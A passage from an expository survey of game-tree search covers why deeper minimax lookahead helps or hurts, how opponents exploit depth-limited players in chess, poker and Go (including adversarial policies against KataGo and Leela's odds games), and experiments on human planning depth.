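The obvious explanation for why looking further ahead helps in chess is that chess resembles an N-game. If White is a queen ahead, White is still ahead after most of the possible next moves, so sibling positions (those reached by one move from the same position) usually have the same winner. Beal, and separately Ivan Bratko and Matjaž Gams, argued this in 1982. The errors in siblings' scores are also related, because siblings have mostly the same pieces on the same squares.

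Pearl was not convinced that neighbouring chess positions are inherently alike. In 1983 he suggested that they look alike partly because people consider only reasonable moves, and that a sufficiently stupid move can ruin any position, however strong. He thought error amplification might still be harming the play of real programs, with other benefits of deeper search hiding the harm.

Kaindl replies that a program that searches every legal move spends most of its time on stupid ones. Most of the positions it reaches are therefore so good for one side that another stupid move would not change who is winning. This seems to answer Pearl's remark about reasonable moves, at least for programs that search every move. Beal also checked the ending of king and pawn against king, where the true values are known, and concluded that its positions cluster enough for deeper search to help.

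Similarity explains why searching deeper does no harm in chess, but it explains less well why searching deeper helps so much. Kaindl points out that depth improved decisions in N-games only modestly, far less than in chess. He attributes the larger gains in chess to tactics. An evaluation function that counts pieces doesn't recognize forks, decoys or overloaded defenders, but a search finds them by playing out the captures. Forced lines matter less in backgammon, and Berliner's very successful backgammon program relied mainly on knowledge instead of search.

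The Chessprogramming wiki reports a 1994 study in which deeper chess search improved play even when the scores at the depth limit were random numbers. The shape of the game tree supplied information that the scores did not. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest score among 30 opponent replies averages about 0.03, while the lowest among 10 averages about 0.09. The searcher therefore prefers moves that leave the opponent fewer replies, which is often sound chess.

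### Early endings

Pearl suggested instead that real games contain traps, moves that end the game abruptly. A program can score a finished game without error, and Pearl showed that deeper search helps if enough of these endings are scattered through the tree, even when all other positions are independent.

Chess games can end early, but perhaps not often enough to explain why deeper search improves play. Kaindl cites statistics from the program MERLIN at the fourth World Computer Chess Championship, where usually fewer than one in a thousand positions in a search tree was a checkmate or stalemate. Search also helps in positions where it finds no ending. The explanation works better if a trap can be any forced win of material, which a piece-counting function scores fairly reliably, but then it is close to Kaindl's point about tactics.

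Pearl also considered whether scores become more accurate as the game goes on. He showed that they would have to improve greatly to offset the pathology, though he again assumed that positions are independent. Kaindl saw no such improvement in the evaluation functions of actual chess programs.

### Scores with more than two values

In *Why Minimax Works*, Luštrek, Bratko and Gams (2005) offered an explanation that does not require sibling positions to be alike. Beal's model has only wins and losses, and the chance of confusing them is the same at every depth. When Luštrek and colleagues replaced wins and losses with real-number scores, and gave each score a random error of the same typical size at every depth, the pathology disappeared.

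Suppose an evaluation function's errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of one pawn. It will wrongly put Black ahead about 31% of the time when White is really half a pawn ahead, but only about once in 740 evaluations when White is three pawns ahead. Each move changes the true value by a limited amount, so positions just below an even one in the search tree are close to even, while positions further down can be clearly won or lost. A deeper search therefore evaluates more positions where the function is unlikely to misjudge who is ahead. Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, says that this is enough to offset the error amplification that Beal found.

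Luštrek also explains why minimax reduces errors when scores are real numbers. Suppose two moves are equally good and the error in each score again has a standard deviation of one pawn. The higher of the two scores is too high by 0.56 pawns on average, but its standard deviation is only 0.83 pawns. It varies less because when one score is much too low, minimax uses the other.

The overestimate of 0.56 does little harm if it is about the same for every position the searcher compares. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, Sadikov and colleagues found that in the chess ending of king and rook against king, backed-up scores could become less accurate with depth while the decisions based on them improved. The error was similar across the positions at the depth limit, so it did not change their order. A theory based only on the accuracy of scores can therefore fail to predict an improvement in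 play.

### What the simulations varied

These explanations are less opposed than they first appear. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, put several of the proposed causes into the same simulated game trees. Their measure was the fraction of correct decisions at one depth divided by the fraction one ply deeper, so a value above 1 means that the extra ply made decisions worse. Zuckerman and colleagues summarise which settings made pathology more likely and more severe:

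| Factor | Setting that favours pathology |
|---|---|
| Legal moves per position | many |
| Number of different scores the evaluation function can return | few |
| Similarity between neighbouring positions | low |

Luštrek's doctoral thesis, *Patologija v hevrističnih preiskovalnih algoritmih* (2007), shows how the number of possible scores, the number of legal moves and the similarity between neighbouring positions interact. Taking maxima removes low scores and taking minima removes high ones, so the range of scores narrows further up the tree. If the evaluation function has only a few possible scores, soon only two remain, and the search behaves like the win-or-loss model. Having more legal moves speeds this up, because each maximum or minimum discards more scores, while similarity between neighbouring positions slows it down.

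Earlier researchers disagreed about whether adding more score values prevents pathology. Bratko and Gams, and Pearl, found that it did not, while Anton Scheucher and Kaindl later found that it sharply reduced the errors of deeper search. Luštrek and colleagues found that the number of values needed rises with the number of legal moves. This may also explain the disagreement, since researchers could easily miss the effect if they added too few values.

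### Pathology in real games

Nau and colleagues also tested two chess endings, a modified version of kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle for one player. In all three games, looking further ahead made decisions worse in some positions. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, this happened in between 5.5% and 9.2% of the chess positions, although deeper search still helped in those endings overall. In the 8-puzzle it happened in 19.7% of positions.

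Kalah, in a modified form, was the first real game to show consistent pathology, provided that players had enough legal moves. As Zuckerman and colleagues describe the rules, games lasted a fixed number of moves, players could "move" from an empty pit, which did nothing, and a player whose last seed landed in the store did not get another turn. The last change removes some of the tactics of ordinary kalah. The result therefore need not contradict the earlier evidence, including Slagle and Dixon's test, that depth is very valuable in kalah, and it does not show that a program for the standard game should search less.

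Zuckerman and colleagues go further and argue that every interesting game has some pathological positions. If both players can win, the tree must contain positions in which every move loses, and searching increases the error in those positions. The argument assumes that errors are independent, as they acknowledge. If an evaluation function scores a position wrongly for a lasting reason, such as a trapped piece it does not detect, it will probably score the positions after it wrongly too, and then the 19% in the table no longer follows.

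Outside two-player games, Luštrek and Bulitko (2008), in *Thinking Too Much*, studied characters finding their way across computer-game maps. More than 90% of the problems showed some pathology, but Luštrek describes it as not very strong and attributes it to the algorithm used, which learned as it went and searched less often when it searched deeper. Neither cause has much to do with minimax.

### Keeping track of errors

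If deeper search is harmful only in parts of the tree, a program could stop early there and continue elsewhere. Zuckerman and colleagues' algorithm, error-minimizing minimax, does this. For each position, it calculates a result and the chance that the result is wrong. It compares the searched result with a direct evaluation and keeps whichever is less likely to be wrong.

In their example, each score at the depth limit has a 10% chance of error, and the searcher looks two plies ahead. After one of its moves, both of the opponent's replies appear to lose for the opponent, so the search result for that position has a 19% chance of being wrong. Evaluating the position directly gives the same result with a 10% chance of error, so the algorithm uses that evaluation instead. This reduces the chance of error at the starting position from 17.3% to 9.1%.

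In P-games with an evaluation function that was wrong 20% of the time, the new algorithm made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax at seven plies. In N-games, the two were about equal when the evaluation function used the share of winning squares. In the modified kalah, the new algorithm beat minimax at every depth, with 10,000 random starting boards per depth.

The comparison gives both algorithms the same search depth, but with equal time minimax could search much further. It can use alpha-beta pruning, which skips scores that the new algorithm needs to calculate errors. In a game where depth helps, as it usually does in chess, the extra depth would probably outweigh the benefit of tracking errors.

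### When the game is not zero-sum

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so deeper search has a clear purpose. In other games, foresight can make every player worse off. Vahab Mirrokni, Nithum Thain and Adrian Vetta analysed lookahead in economic settings in 2012. In *Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games*, Kroer and Sandholm (2020) note that the 2012 results concern four specific games, not games in general.

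Foresight can backfire in a market with two producers. The firms choose outputs $q_1$ and $q_2$, production costs nothing, and the price is $1-q_1-q_2$. A firm that does not look ahead takes the other firm's output $q$ as fixed and makes half of what is left of the market, $(1-q)/2$. A firm that looks one step ahead expects its rival to respond this way, so it makes 1/2 to get the rival to make less.

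| Who looks ahead | Outputs | Price | Profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither firm | 1/3 and 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.111 and 0.111 |
| First firm only | 1/2 and 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.125 and 0.063 |
| Both firms | 1/2 and 1/2 | 0 | 0 and 0 |

Looking ahead raises a firm's profit if its rival does not do the same. If both look ahead, each expects the other to cut back, neither does, and both earn nothing. The cause is the same as in depth-limited minimax, where the searcher treats a copy of itself as a player who looks less far ahead. In chess this occasionally produces a wrong prediction, but here it eliminates all profit. If each firm instead gives equal weight to its profit before and after the rival's response, each produces 3/8 and earns about 0.094, still less than without foresight. When both firms look ahead, buyers get more goods at a lower price, so the extra lookahead benefits buyers but hurts the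 firms.

Carla Groenland and Guido Schäfer (2018) studied congestion games, in which the value of a road or other resource to each player depends on how many players use it. Players choose one after another, and each looks ahead to the choices of a set number of later players. Looking further ahead did not necessarily produce better outcomes. Even in very simple road networks, players who looked all the way ahead could end up in an arrangement where one of them would do better by switching roads. This could not happen when players did not look ahead at all. Groenland and Schäfer traced the problem to ties. A later player who is indifferent between two roads may take either, and an earlier player who looks that far ahead may choose a worse road because it expects the later player to take a particular one.

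## What a player who knows the searcher can gain, and at what risk

Searching deeper usually helps, but unless the searcher can reach the end of the game, an opponent who knows its depth limit can set a trap just beyond it. The opponent may have to play a slightly worse move to set the trap, and ends up worse off if the searcher doesn't fall into it.

### A trap beyond the depth limit

Suppose the trapper can make a quiet move, worth 1 to the trapper, or offer a pawn. The offer is worth 0 if the searcher declines and 9 if the searcher accepts.

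The searcher looks two plies ahead, at its own move and the trapper's reply. If it takes the pawn, it sees two replies, which it scores at +3 and +4 for itself. It expects the +3 reply, which is still better than its score of 0 for declining, so it takes the pawn. The trapper then plays the +4 reply, which looks to the searcher like a second mistake but wins the searcher's queen on the trapper's next move. A searcher looking four plies ahead would have seen the loss and declined the pawn.

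A player who uses ordinary minimax with a deeper search sees that taking the pawn loses and expects the searcher to see this too, so the player values the offer at 0 and plays the quiet move instead. A player with a correct model of the two-ply searcher values the offer at 9.

If the searcher takes the pawn with probability $p$, the offer is worth $9p$ on average, so it beats the quiet move when $p>1/9$. The threshold is this low because a declined offer leaves the trapper only one point worse off than the quiet move would. If a declined offer left the trapper at −7, the offer would beat the quiet move only if the searcher took the pawn more than half the time.

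The trapper also has to be right about the 9. In Donkers's Lines of Action tournaments, players with a correct opponent model lost because they overrated the positions they were aiming for. Here the trapper's deeper search has already checked that the combination works, so only the prediction of the searcher's play is uncertain. A trapper who searches no deeper than the searcher can't be sure that the combination works.

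An opponent with a copy of the program may be able to beat it without understanding its weaknesses. If the program always plays the same move in the same position, the opponent can practise against the copy until they win once, then repeat the winning game. Programs that vary their openings or search for different lengths of time are harder to beat this way.

### Speculative play

Offering the pawn is speculative play, which means choosing a move that may not be optimal because the opponent is likely to answer it badly. Jansen (1990), in *Problematic Positions and Speculative Play*, pointed out that the question mark chess writers put after a bad move can indicate a loss of minimax value, but an exclamation mark cannot indicate a gain, because no move turns a lost position into a drawn or won one. He concluded that the exclamation mark's meaning must come from the psychology of the game.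 By this standard the pawn offer deserves a question mark even if it wins, because it lowers the minimax value from 1 to 0.

Jansen (1993) also wrote that research on game programs had largely neglected the opponent's characteristics. His program for defending rook against queen, described earlier, was one attempt to use them.

*Reference Fallible Endgame Play*, which builds on Jansen's work, shows when this kind of defence stops being useful. In its model, the attacker has a won ending but sometimes chooses poor moves, and a number called competence measures how rarely this happens. As competence rises, the expected length of the game approaches its length under perfect play. Beyond a certain competence, the attacker's mistakes add less than one move on average. A defence that shortens the theoretical win by a move then loses more than it can expect to gain from those mistakes, so the defender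 should play the optimal move. The model can also describe an attacker who, for example, always sees a win or loss within ten plies but makes mistakes beyond that.

A search program can also assume that its opponent looks less far ahead than it does. *Strategies Anticipating a Difference in Search Depth using Opponent-Model Search* (2001) presents a method in which the player searches to depth $D$ and models an opponent who searches only to a smaller depth $d$. The extra work of modelling the opponent would otherwise reduce how deep the player can search, so the method includes a pruning technique that, in the best case, is about as efficient as alpha-beta is for minimax. Experiments in Othello and on artificial game trees supported the method.

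### Exploiting limited lookahead in poker

Kroer and Sandholm studied the same problem in games with hidden information. One player, the exploiter, can reason about the whole game. The other looks $k$ plies ahead and has an evaluation function $h$. At an information set $I$, the limited player gives each action $a$ the value

$$\max_{\text{own later moves}}\;\sum_{s\in I}\Pr(s\mid I)\sum_{s'}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')$$

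where $s$ is a position it might be in and $s'$ is a position $k$ plies further on. It then picks an action with the highest value.

The probabilities come from the exploiter's actual strategy, so the limited player predicts the exploiter perfectly up to its depth limit, whereas a minimax searcher assumes the worst reply. The limited player's only weakness is that it relies on $h$ for everything beyond that limit.

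The exploiter commits to a strategy first, and the limited player responds. Kroer and Sandholm asked how hard it is to find the best strategy to commit to. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the game tree. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

| What the limited player can see | Lookahead | How it breaks ties | Finding the exploiter's best strategy |
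|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1 ply | By a fixed rule, or against the exploiter | Polynomial time |
| Everything | 1 ply | In the exploiter's favour | NP-hard, even to come within 7/8 of the best result |
| Everything | 2 plies or more | Any way | NP-hard |
| Some information sets contain six or more positions | 1 ply | Any way | NP-hard |

In the easy case, the limited player moves to the next position with the highest score, whatever the exploiter plans to do later, so the exploiter can work out these moves in advance and respond to them. With a longer lookahead, the limited player's choices depend on the exploiter's later moves, so the exploiter has to choose those moves partly for their effect on earlier decisions. Ties are harder to handle when the limited player breaks them in the exploiter's favour, because the exploiter then needs one plan that makes the best use of many ties at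 once. If the limited player breaks ties against the exploiter, the problem becomes an ordinary zero-sum game.

Finding a Nash equilibrium is also easy if the limited player sees everything and looks one ply ahead, but hard if the player looks further ahead or faces hidden information.

Kroer and Sandholm wrote programs for the hard cases and tested them on two small poker games, Kuhn poker and KJ. Kuhn poker's tree has 55 positions. KJ has 199 positions and is played with two kings and two jacks, with one private card for each player, one shared card and two rounds of betting. Their algorithm solved most of these games within two seconds, but did not finish in two hours on Leduc hold'em, a poker game with 1,935 positions.

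The limited player's evaluation function gave the exact value of each position in some equilibrium. The player often secured the value of the game, but not always. In Kuhn poker, the exploiter, who moved first, could still beat a player who looked one ply ahead, but a player who looked two plies ahead got the full value of the game.

Kuhn poker, with the same stakes as in the earlier example, shows how this can happen. In one equilibrium, the first player always checks (declines to bet) at the start. If the second player then bets, the first player always calls with the King, calls a third of the time with the Queen, and folds the Jack.

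Suppose the second player holds the Jack and the first player has checked. Checking loses one chip. By the equilibrium values, a bluff loses two chips against the King and breaks even on average against the Queen. If the first player is equally likely to hold either card, checking and bluffing both score −1.

The exploiter can break this tie by betting at the start one time in ten when it holds the King. A check then makes it slightly more likely that the exploiter holds the Queen, so the bluff scores about −0.95 and the one-ply player always bluffs with the Jack. The exploiter then always calls with the Queen. The one-ply player doesn't adjust, because its search stops at the bet. A two-ply player's search includes the call, so it stops bluffing.

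| First player's strategy | Average result against the one-ply player | Average result against the two-ply player |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | −0.06 chips | −0.06 chips |
| Exploiting strategy | +0.15 chips | −0.17 chips |

The exploiter gains about 0.21 chips per hand if its model of the opponent is right and loses about 0.11 if the opponent looks one ply further than the model assumes. To profit on average, it has to be right more than about 35% of the time.

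Kroer and Sandholm also added random errors to the evaluation function. In Kuhn poker, the exploiter's winnings rose steadily with the size of the errors. In KJ, looking two plies ahead instead of one greatly reduced the limited player's losses when errors were small, but made little difference when errors were large and affected every position independently.

Kroer and Sandholm warn that the exploiter must know $h$, and that a player who is wrong about it can be exploited in turn. A poker opponent has good reason to look for such mistakes, but they think the risk matters less in some practical uses, such as planning ticket inspections, where fare dodgers are unlikely to study the inspectors' mistaken beliefs about them.

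### Beating KataGo

Opponents can also learn to exploit weaknesses in much larger programs, such as KataGo, a Go program far stronger than any human. KataGo uses Monte Carlo tree search instead of minimax, so its defeats are only indirect evidence about depth-limited minimax. But like depth-limited minimax, it combines limited search with an evaluation function, and during search it predicts the opponent's moves with its own neural network.

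Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker by having it play many games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it used KataGo's network to predict the reply. This explicit opponent model was deliberately simple and ignored KataGo's own search.

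Wang and colleagues' first attacker got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo, and it won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing early, and the attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

They trained a second attacker against this improved version, using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captures the whole group. These are its results against ordinary KataGo, where a visit is roughly one step in extending the search tree:

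| KataGo's search per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits, and ten million visits take over an hour per move on powerful home computers. More search helped, but much less than it would against a trap a few plies past a depth limit. The network seems to misjudge ring-shaped groups in general, so searching further often leads to more positions it misjudges. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the group.

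The attacker was so specialized that it played very poorly against everyone else, and even amateurs could beat it. Its wins also depended on predicting its opponent's replies accurately. Against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, it still predicted replies with KataGo's network and won only 6.1% and 3.5% of games.

Strong Go players can also exploit KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from the attacker's games and won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. The researcher also won after giving KataGo a nine-stone head start, which would normally make a professional impossible to beat. A strong player can try the ring attack and return to ordinary play if it fails.

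KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the ring attack to the program's training. The original attacker then almost never won, but after further training its win rate rose back to 47% at 4,096 visits.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo. One alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small areas of the board step by step, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

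| Defence | Defended program's visits | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers used some form of ring attack. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack on the December version, which made KataGo give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games at 512 visits but was less effective when KataGo searched more.

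The defences worked well against attacks the program had already faced. After nine rounds, the program beat all the earlier attackers, but only games against the last attacker and newly trained ones show how exploitable it still was. One new attacker, using less than 5% as much computation as the defended program, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096.

The vision transformer was also vulnerable, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the problem comes from self-play. A program that trains only against an opponent with the same strength and habits may never encounter the positions it misjudges. Depth-limited minimax has a similar weakness because it assumes that the opponent uses the same evaluation function.

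### Leela's games without a piece

Exploitation is particularly useful to a player who is already losing, such as the second player in nim-5 once four matches are left. A chess engine that starts without a knight, rook or queen is in a similar situation.

Leela Chess Zero has versions for these games, known as odds games. These versions use neural networks trained for odds play and settings that treat the opponent as weaker than the engine. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, compares the approach to giving up safe, random play in rock-paper-scissors.

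The Leela team has reported matches against several strong human players:

| Odds | Opponents | Time per player | Leela's wins, draws and losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14, 2, 2 |
| Rook | Players with an average rating of 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18, 8, 5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39, 11, 9 |

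*Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports the first result, and *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) reports the other two. In the long games in Jerusalem, Leela itself played at blitz speed. It played for complicated positions and usually won after its human opponent made one serious mistake and several smaller ones. Every human who won a rook-odds game scored at least 97% on an accuracy measure based on Stockfish's analysis.

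Extra thinking time greatly helped the humans. The Leela Chess Zero project estimated that Leela's rook-odds results matched a rating of about 2909 in blitz but about 2321 in the long games. Part of the gap may be because the players were different, but a trap is less useful when the opponent has time to find it.

Leela also loses points when its model of the opponent is wrong. The odds versions treat the opponent as strong enough to score 50% against Leela when it starts without a piece. Leela therefore often allows a draw by repetition if the opening goes badly. Weaker players accept these draws, while stronger ones play on and often lose. This helps explain why Leela's performance rating in Jerusalem was higher against titled players than against the field as a whole.

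People can learn to exploit Leela too. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela started without its queen and its opponent started without a knight. Titled players could win $300 with a winning score over 30 consecutive blitz games. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players, succeeded. He lost more games than he won on his first day but scored 20–14 overall. He said it had helped that he had already played many fast games against Leela's queen-odds versions.

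These matches do not show how much of Leela's success comes from modelling the opponent rather than from its general strength, because the humans did not play an equally strong engine without the odds settings.

### Limiting the risk

A player who wants to exploit an opponent usually has to leave equilibrium. *Subgame solving without common knowledge* proves a version of this result for affine equilibrium, a weaker kind of equilibrium. No Nash equilibrium strategy can exploit an affine equilibrium, so an opponent who exploits one has to become exploitable too. A player who answers "always rock" with paper in the doubled-stakes game also becomes exploitable.

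A restricted Nash response, which Michael Johanson, Martin Zinkevich and Michael Bowling introduced in 2008, allows for the possibility that the player's model of the opponent is wrong. *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (Milec, Kubíček and Lisý, 2021) explains it as a game whose first step, hidden from the player, determines how the opponent will play. With probability $p$, the opponent follows the model. Otherwise, the opponent responds as well as possible to the player's strategy. Because the player cannot tell the two cases apart, the same strategy has to serve for both.

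Suppose the model in the doubled-stakes game is that the opponent always shows rock. The player's strategy then depends on $p$ as follows, where the gain is the player's average result if the model is right.

| Probability $p$ that the model is right | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Gain | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 40% to 80% | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.6 | 0.4 |
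| Above 80% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 2 |

A simpler way to reduce the risk is to play the best response some of the time and the equilibrium mixture the rest. To gain 0.6 this way, the player must choose the best response 60% of the time, which gives an exploitability of 1.2. The restricted response achieves the same gain with a third of the exploitability. It never plays scissors, which loses to rock, but plays rock often enough to limit the loss if the opponent switches to scissors.

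Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm set a stricter standard in *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (2015). The player must average at least the value of the game over a series of rounds, whatever the opponent does. The player can still deviate from equilibrium after the opponent makes a "gift", a mistake that loses points even against equilibrium play. In Kuhn poker, calling a bet with the Jack is a gift, because the Jack always loses. The player can then risk as much as the gift was worth. The doubled-stakes game has no gifts, because every move earns zero against the equilibrium mixture. A player who insists on this guarantee can therefore never start exploiting "always rock".

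Libratus used gifts, the amounts an opponent loses through mistakes, within a single hand of poker. Kroer and Sandholm explain that the program calculated a minimum for how much its opponent had already lost this way. When it solved the rest of the hand, it could safely give that amount back, so it had more strategies to choose from.

Milec and colleagues combined opponent models with depth-limited search in larger games. Their simpler method searches for a best response to the model, but assumes that the opponent plays perfectly beyond the depth limit. With exact values at the limit, it never earns less than the value of the game against an opponent who matches the model. They tested it against opponents who chose moves at random, in Leduc hold'em and in Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid for points. The table shows how much of the highest possible gain each method achieved:

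| Game | Best equilibrium strategy | Search 1 action ahead | Search 3 actions ahead | Search 5 actions ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc hold'em | 32.6% | 74.4% | 96% | 97.1% |
| Goofspiel with 5 cards | 50.4% | 93.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Goofspiel with 6 cards | 45.9% | 90.7% | 100% | 100% |

Looking further ahead did not help against every opponent. Sometimes a player who searched deeper exploited an early mistake and so never reached a part of the game where the opponent would have made a larger one.

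In full two-player hold'em, the method beat Slumbot by 1,774 ± 137 mbb/g. Modicum and Student of Games, which aim for equilibrium, had beaten it by about 10 mbb/g. The comparison is inexact because Slumbot's strategy has changed over time. The exploiting program also had a copy of Slumbot's strategy, which a player in an ordinary match would not have, and it had no protection if that copy was wrong.

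For that protection, Milec and colleagues developed a depth-limited restricted Nash response. Apart from errors in the values and in the solving, they prove that

$$\text{exploitability}\;\leq\;\frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{gain}$$

where $p$ is again the probability given to the model. At $p=1/2$, the player risks no more than it stands to gain. In Leduc hold'em the exploitability was usually much lower than this, rarely reaching a tenth of the gain. The method could earn more than twice as much as the best equilibrium strategy while remaining almost unexploitable. The bound was less useful when the values at the depth limit were inaccurate and the opponent played close to equilibrium. There was then little to gain, and the player's exploitability could exceed it.

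The method also needs more computation than ordinary search in poker. Standard safe solving prevents a new strategy from becoming more exploitable, but a player who exploits a model has to accept some increase in exploitability and measure it accurately. Milec and colleagues show that the usual techniques can overestimate or underestimate this increase. Their solution keeps every part of the game that the program has already solved on the way to the current position, so each new search is larger than the last. This is practical in short games such as poker and Goofspiel, but not in games as long as Stratego.

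## How people look ahead and how they think about opponents

Economists and psychologists have run experiments with games to find out which of these ways of reasoning people use. The experiments measure how many moves ahead a person looks and how many steps of "she thinks that I think" a person takes, two depths that are easy to confuse.

Some games require only looking ahead or only reasoning about opponents. In nim, the only difficulty is looking far enough ahead. In a game where everyone names a number at the same time, there are no later moves to consider, so the only difficulty is guessing how the others will reason. In depth-limited minimax, the two depths increase together, because each extra ply of search also adds a level of players reasoning about each other, but people can look ahead to one depth and reason about opponents to another.

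### Learning to reason backwards

Gneezy, Rustichini and Vostroknutov (2010), in *Experience and insight in the Race game*, studied looking ahead in isolation. A marker starts on square 1 of a 15-square track. Two players take turns moving it forward one, two or three squares, and whoever reaches square 15 wins. This is nim with 14 matches instead of five. The player to move can force a win from any square except 3, 7 and 11, by moving to the next of these squares or to square 15.

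In the main experiment, 72 people played 20 rounds in fixed pairs, and the player who won more rounds received $20. An error is a move that gives up a winning position.

| Square the player moves from | Plies needed to see the win | Errors in rounds 1–10 | Errors in rounds 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 7 | 52% | 12% |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 5 | 34% | 4% |
| 8, 9 or 10 | 3 | 9% | 1% |
| 12, 13 or 14 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

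Random moves from the first three groups of squares would be errors about two-thirds of the time. Players made errors on 59% of their first moves in the first round, which is little better than chance. A three-ply searcher with no useful scores at its depth limit would produce a similar pattern, playing perfectly from square 8 onwards and guessing before that.

The players improved, which such a searcher would never do. In the last round, the 72 players made only one error in 145 moves. Fifty-two of them then played a longer version that allowed moves of up to four squares, and their play showed that they had learned a method as well as a list of squares. In the first five rounds, they made errors from the opening squares 33% of the time, although random play would now have been wrong more often.

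Gneezy and colleagues asked another 16 people to think aloud while they played. All but one began by looking forward from the current position. They could not follow every line, so they ignored some and often kept those in which the opponent made a move that let them win. This is the reverse of minimax, which assumes the opponent will make the reply that is worst for the player. Their approach changed when the marker reached square 11 and they saw that every move from there lost. They worked back from this to square 7, and all but four got back to square 3 within ten rounds.

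Even after they had learned the winning moves, players in the main experiment seem to have retraced the line of play to the end each time, rather than remembering which squares won. Those who thought aloud did this in words. Moves took 4.0 seconds on average when players were on squares 12 to 14, 6.6 seconds on squares 8 to 10, and 8.2 seconds on square 7. If players had used backward induction, which replaces a solved position with its result, all these moves would have been equally quick.

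### Planning depth in four-in-a-row

The race game has a short rule that players can discover. Most board games have no such rule, so players have to keep searching. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) uses a larger version of tic-tac-toe. Players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins.

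The researchers fitted a search program to each person's moves. Its evaluation function is a weighted count of patterns, such as three pieces in a row with room for a fourth. The program repeatedly extends the line that currently looks best for both sides, drops moves with low scores, and takes the lowest value when the opponent is to move. This is a form of minimax, but it searches some lines much deeper than others. The program imitates human mistakes by adding random errors to the scores and sometimes ignoring a pattern.

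When 40 people played against each other on a board with 36 squares, the program predicted 41% of the moves that were not used to fit it. It also predicted how long players would think, though less precisely. In a separate experiment, the squares it examined resembled those that players looked at. Van Opheusden and colleagues compared the program with 22 alternatives and found that removing any of the tree search, the pattern scores or the oversights made its predictions worse.

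Thirty people then practised for five sessions. Their estimated planning depth, measured as the length of the line that the program calculated as best for both sides, grew by about a quarter of a ply per session. Their playing strength rose by 90 Elo points. The researchers attribute 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights, while slightly worse pattern weights lowered playing strength by about 7 points. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, planning depth also grew over their first 100 games, but unlike in the laboratory, pattern weights improved as well. The app users had started with worse weights than the laboratory players, so they had more room to improve.

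The estimated depths, mostly between four and six plies, are less reliable than the finding that depth increases with practice. They are higher than players' own reports and earlier estimates. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that random errors add up along each line their program searches, so its plans for later moves are vague. The program also often keeps searching after it has in effect made its choice, while people stop sooner. With a version that stops earlier, the estimated depths are lower but still increase with practice.

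When 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, they planned further ahead with more time but played no better. The fitted program suggests that they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled the benefit. When people search a ply deeper, the quality of their evaluation can change too, which was not the case for Thompson's versions of Belle.

Psychologists have long argued about whether chess experts search deeper or recognize more patterns. In *Searching for answers*, Gobet and Waters (2023) consider the study by van Opheusden and colleagues an important contribution to that debate, but note that its game is relatively simple. In a memory test, experienced players were better at reconstructing the patterns that the program uses for its scores. This suggests that the two explanations are connected, because a player who recognizes patterns faster can evaluate more positions in the same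 time. Van Opheusden and colleagues expect knowledge of patterns to matter more in chess, which has many that are far from obvious.

People don't look nearly as far ahead when a game is new to them. In *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024) asked 484 people to judge new board games from their rules alone. The 121 games were all variations on getting several pieces in a row. Some people estimated the chances of a first-player win or a draw, and others rated how fun the game would be.

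A simple program predicted participants' judgments of likely outcomes well. It simulated 20 games, many of them unfinished, between players who looked at most one step ahead and preferred squares that were near the centre, lengthened their own line, or blocked the opponent's. Many participants tried out moves for both sides on a practice board, often playing far from optimally. Participants were judging games rather than playing to win, so the study does not show how far ahead they could have looked with an incentive.

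### Bargaining with robots

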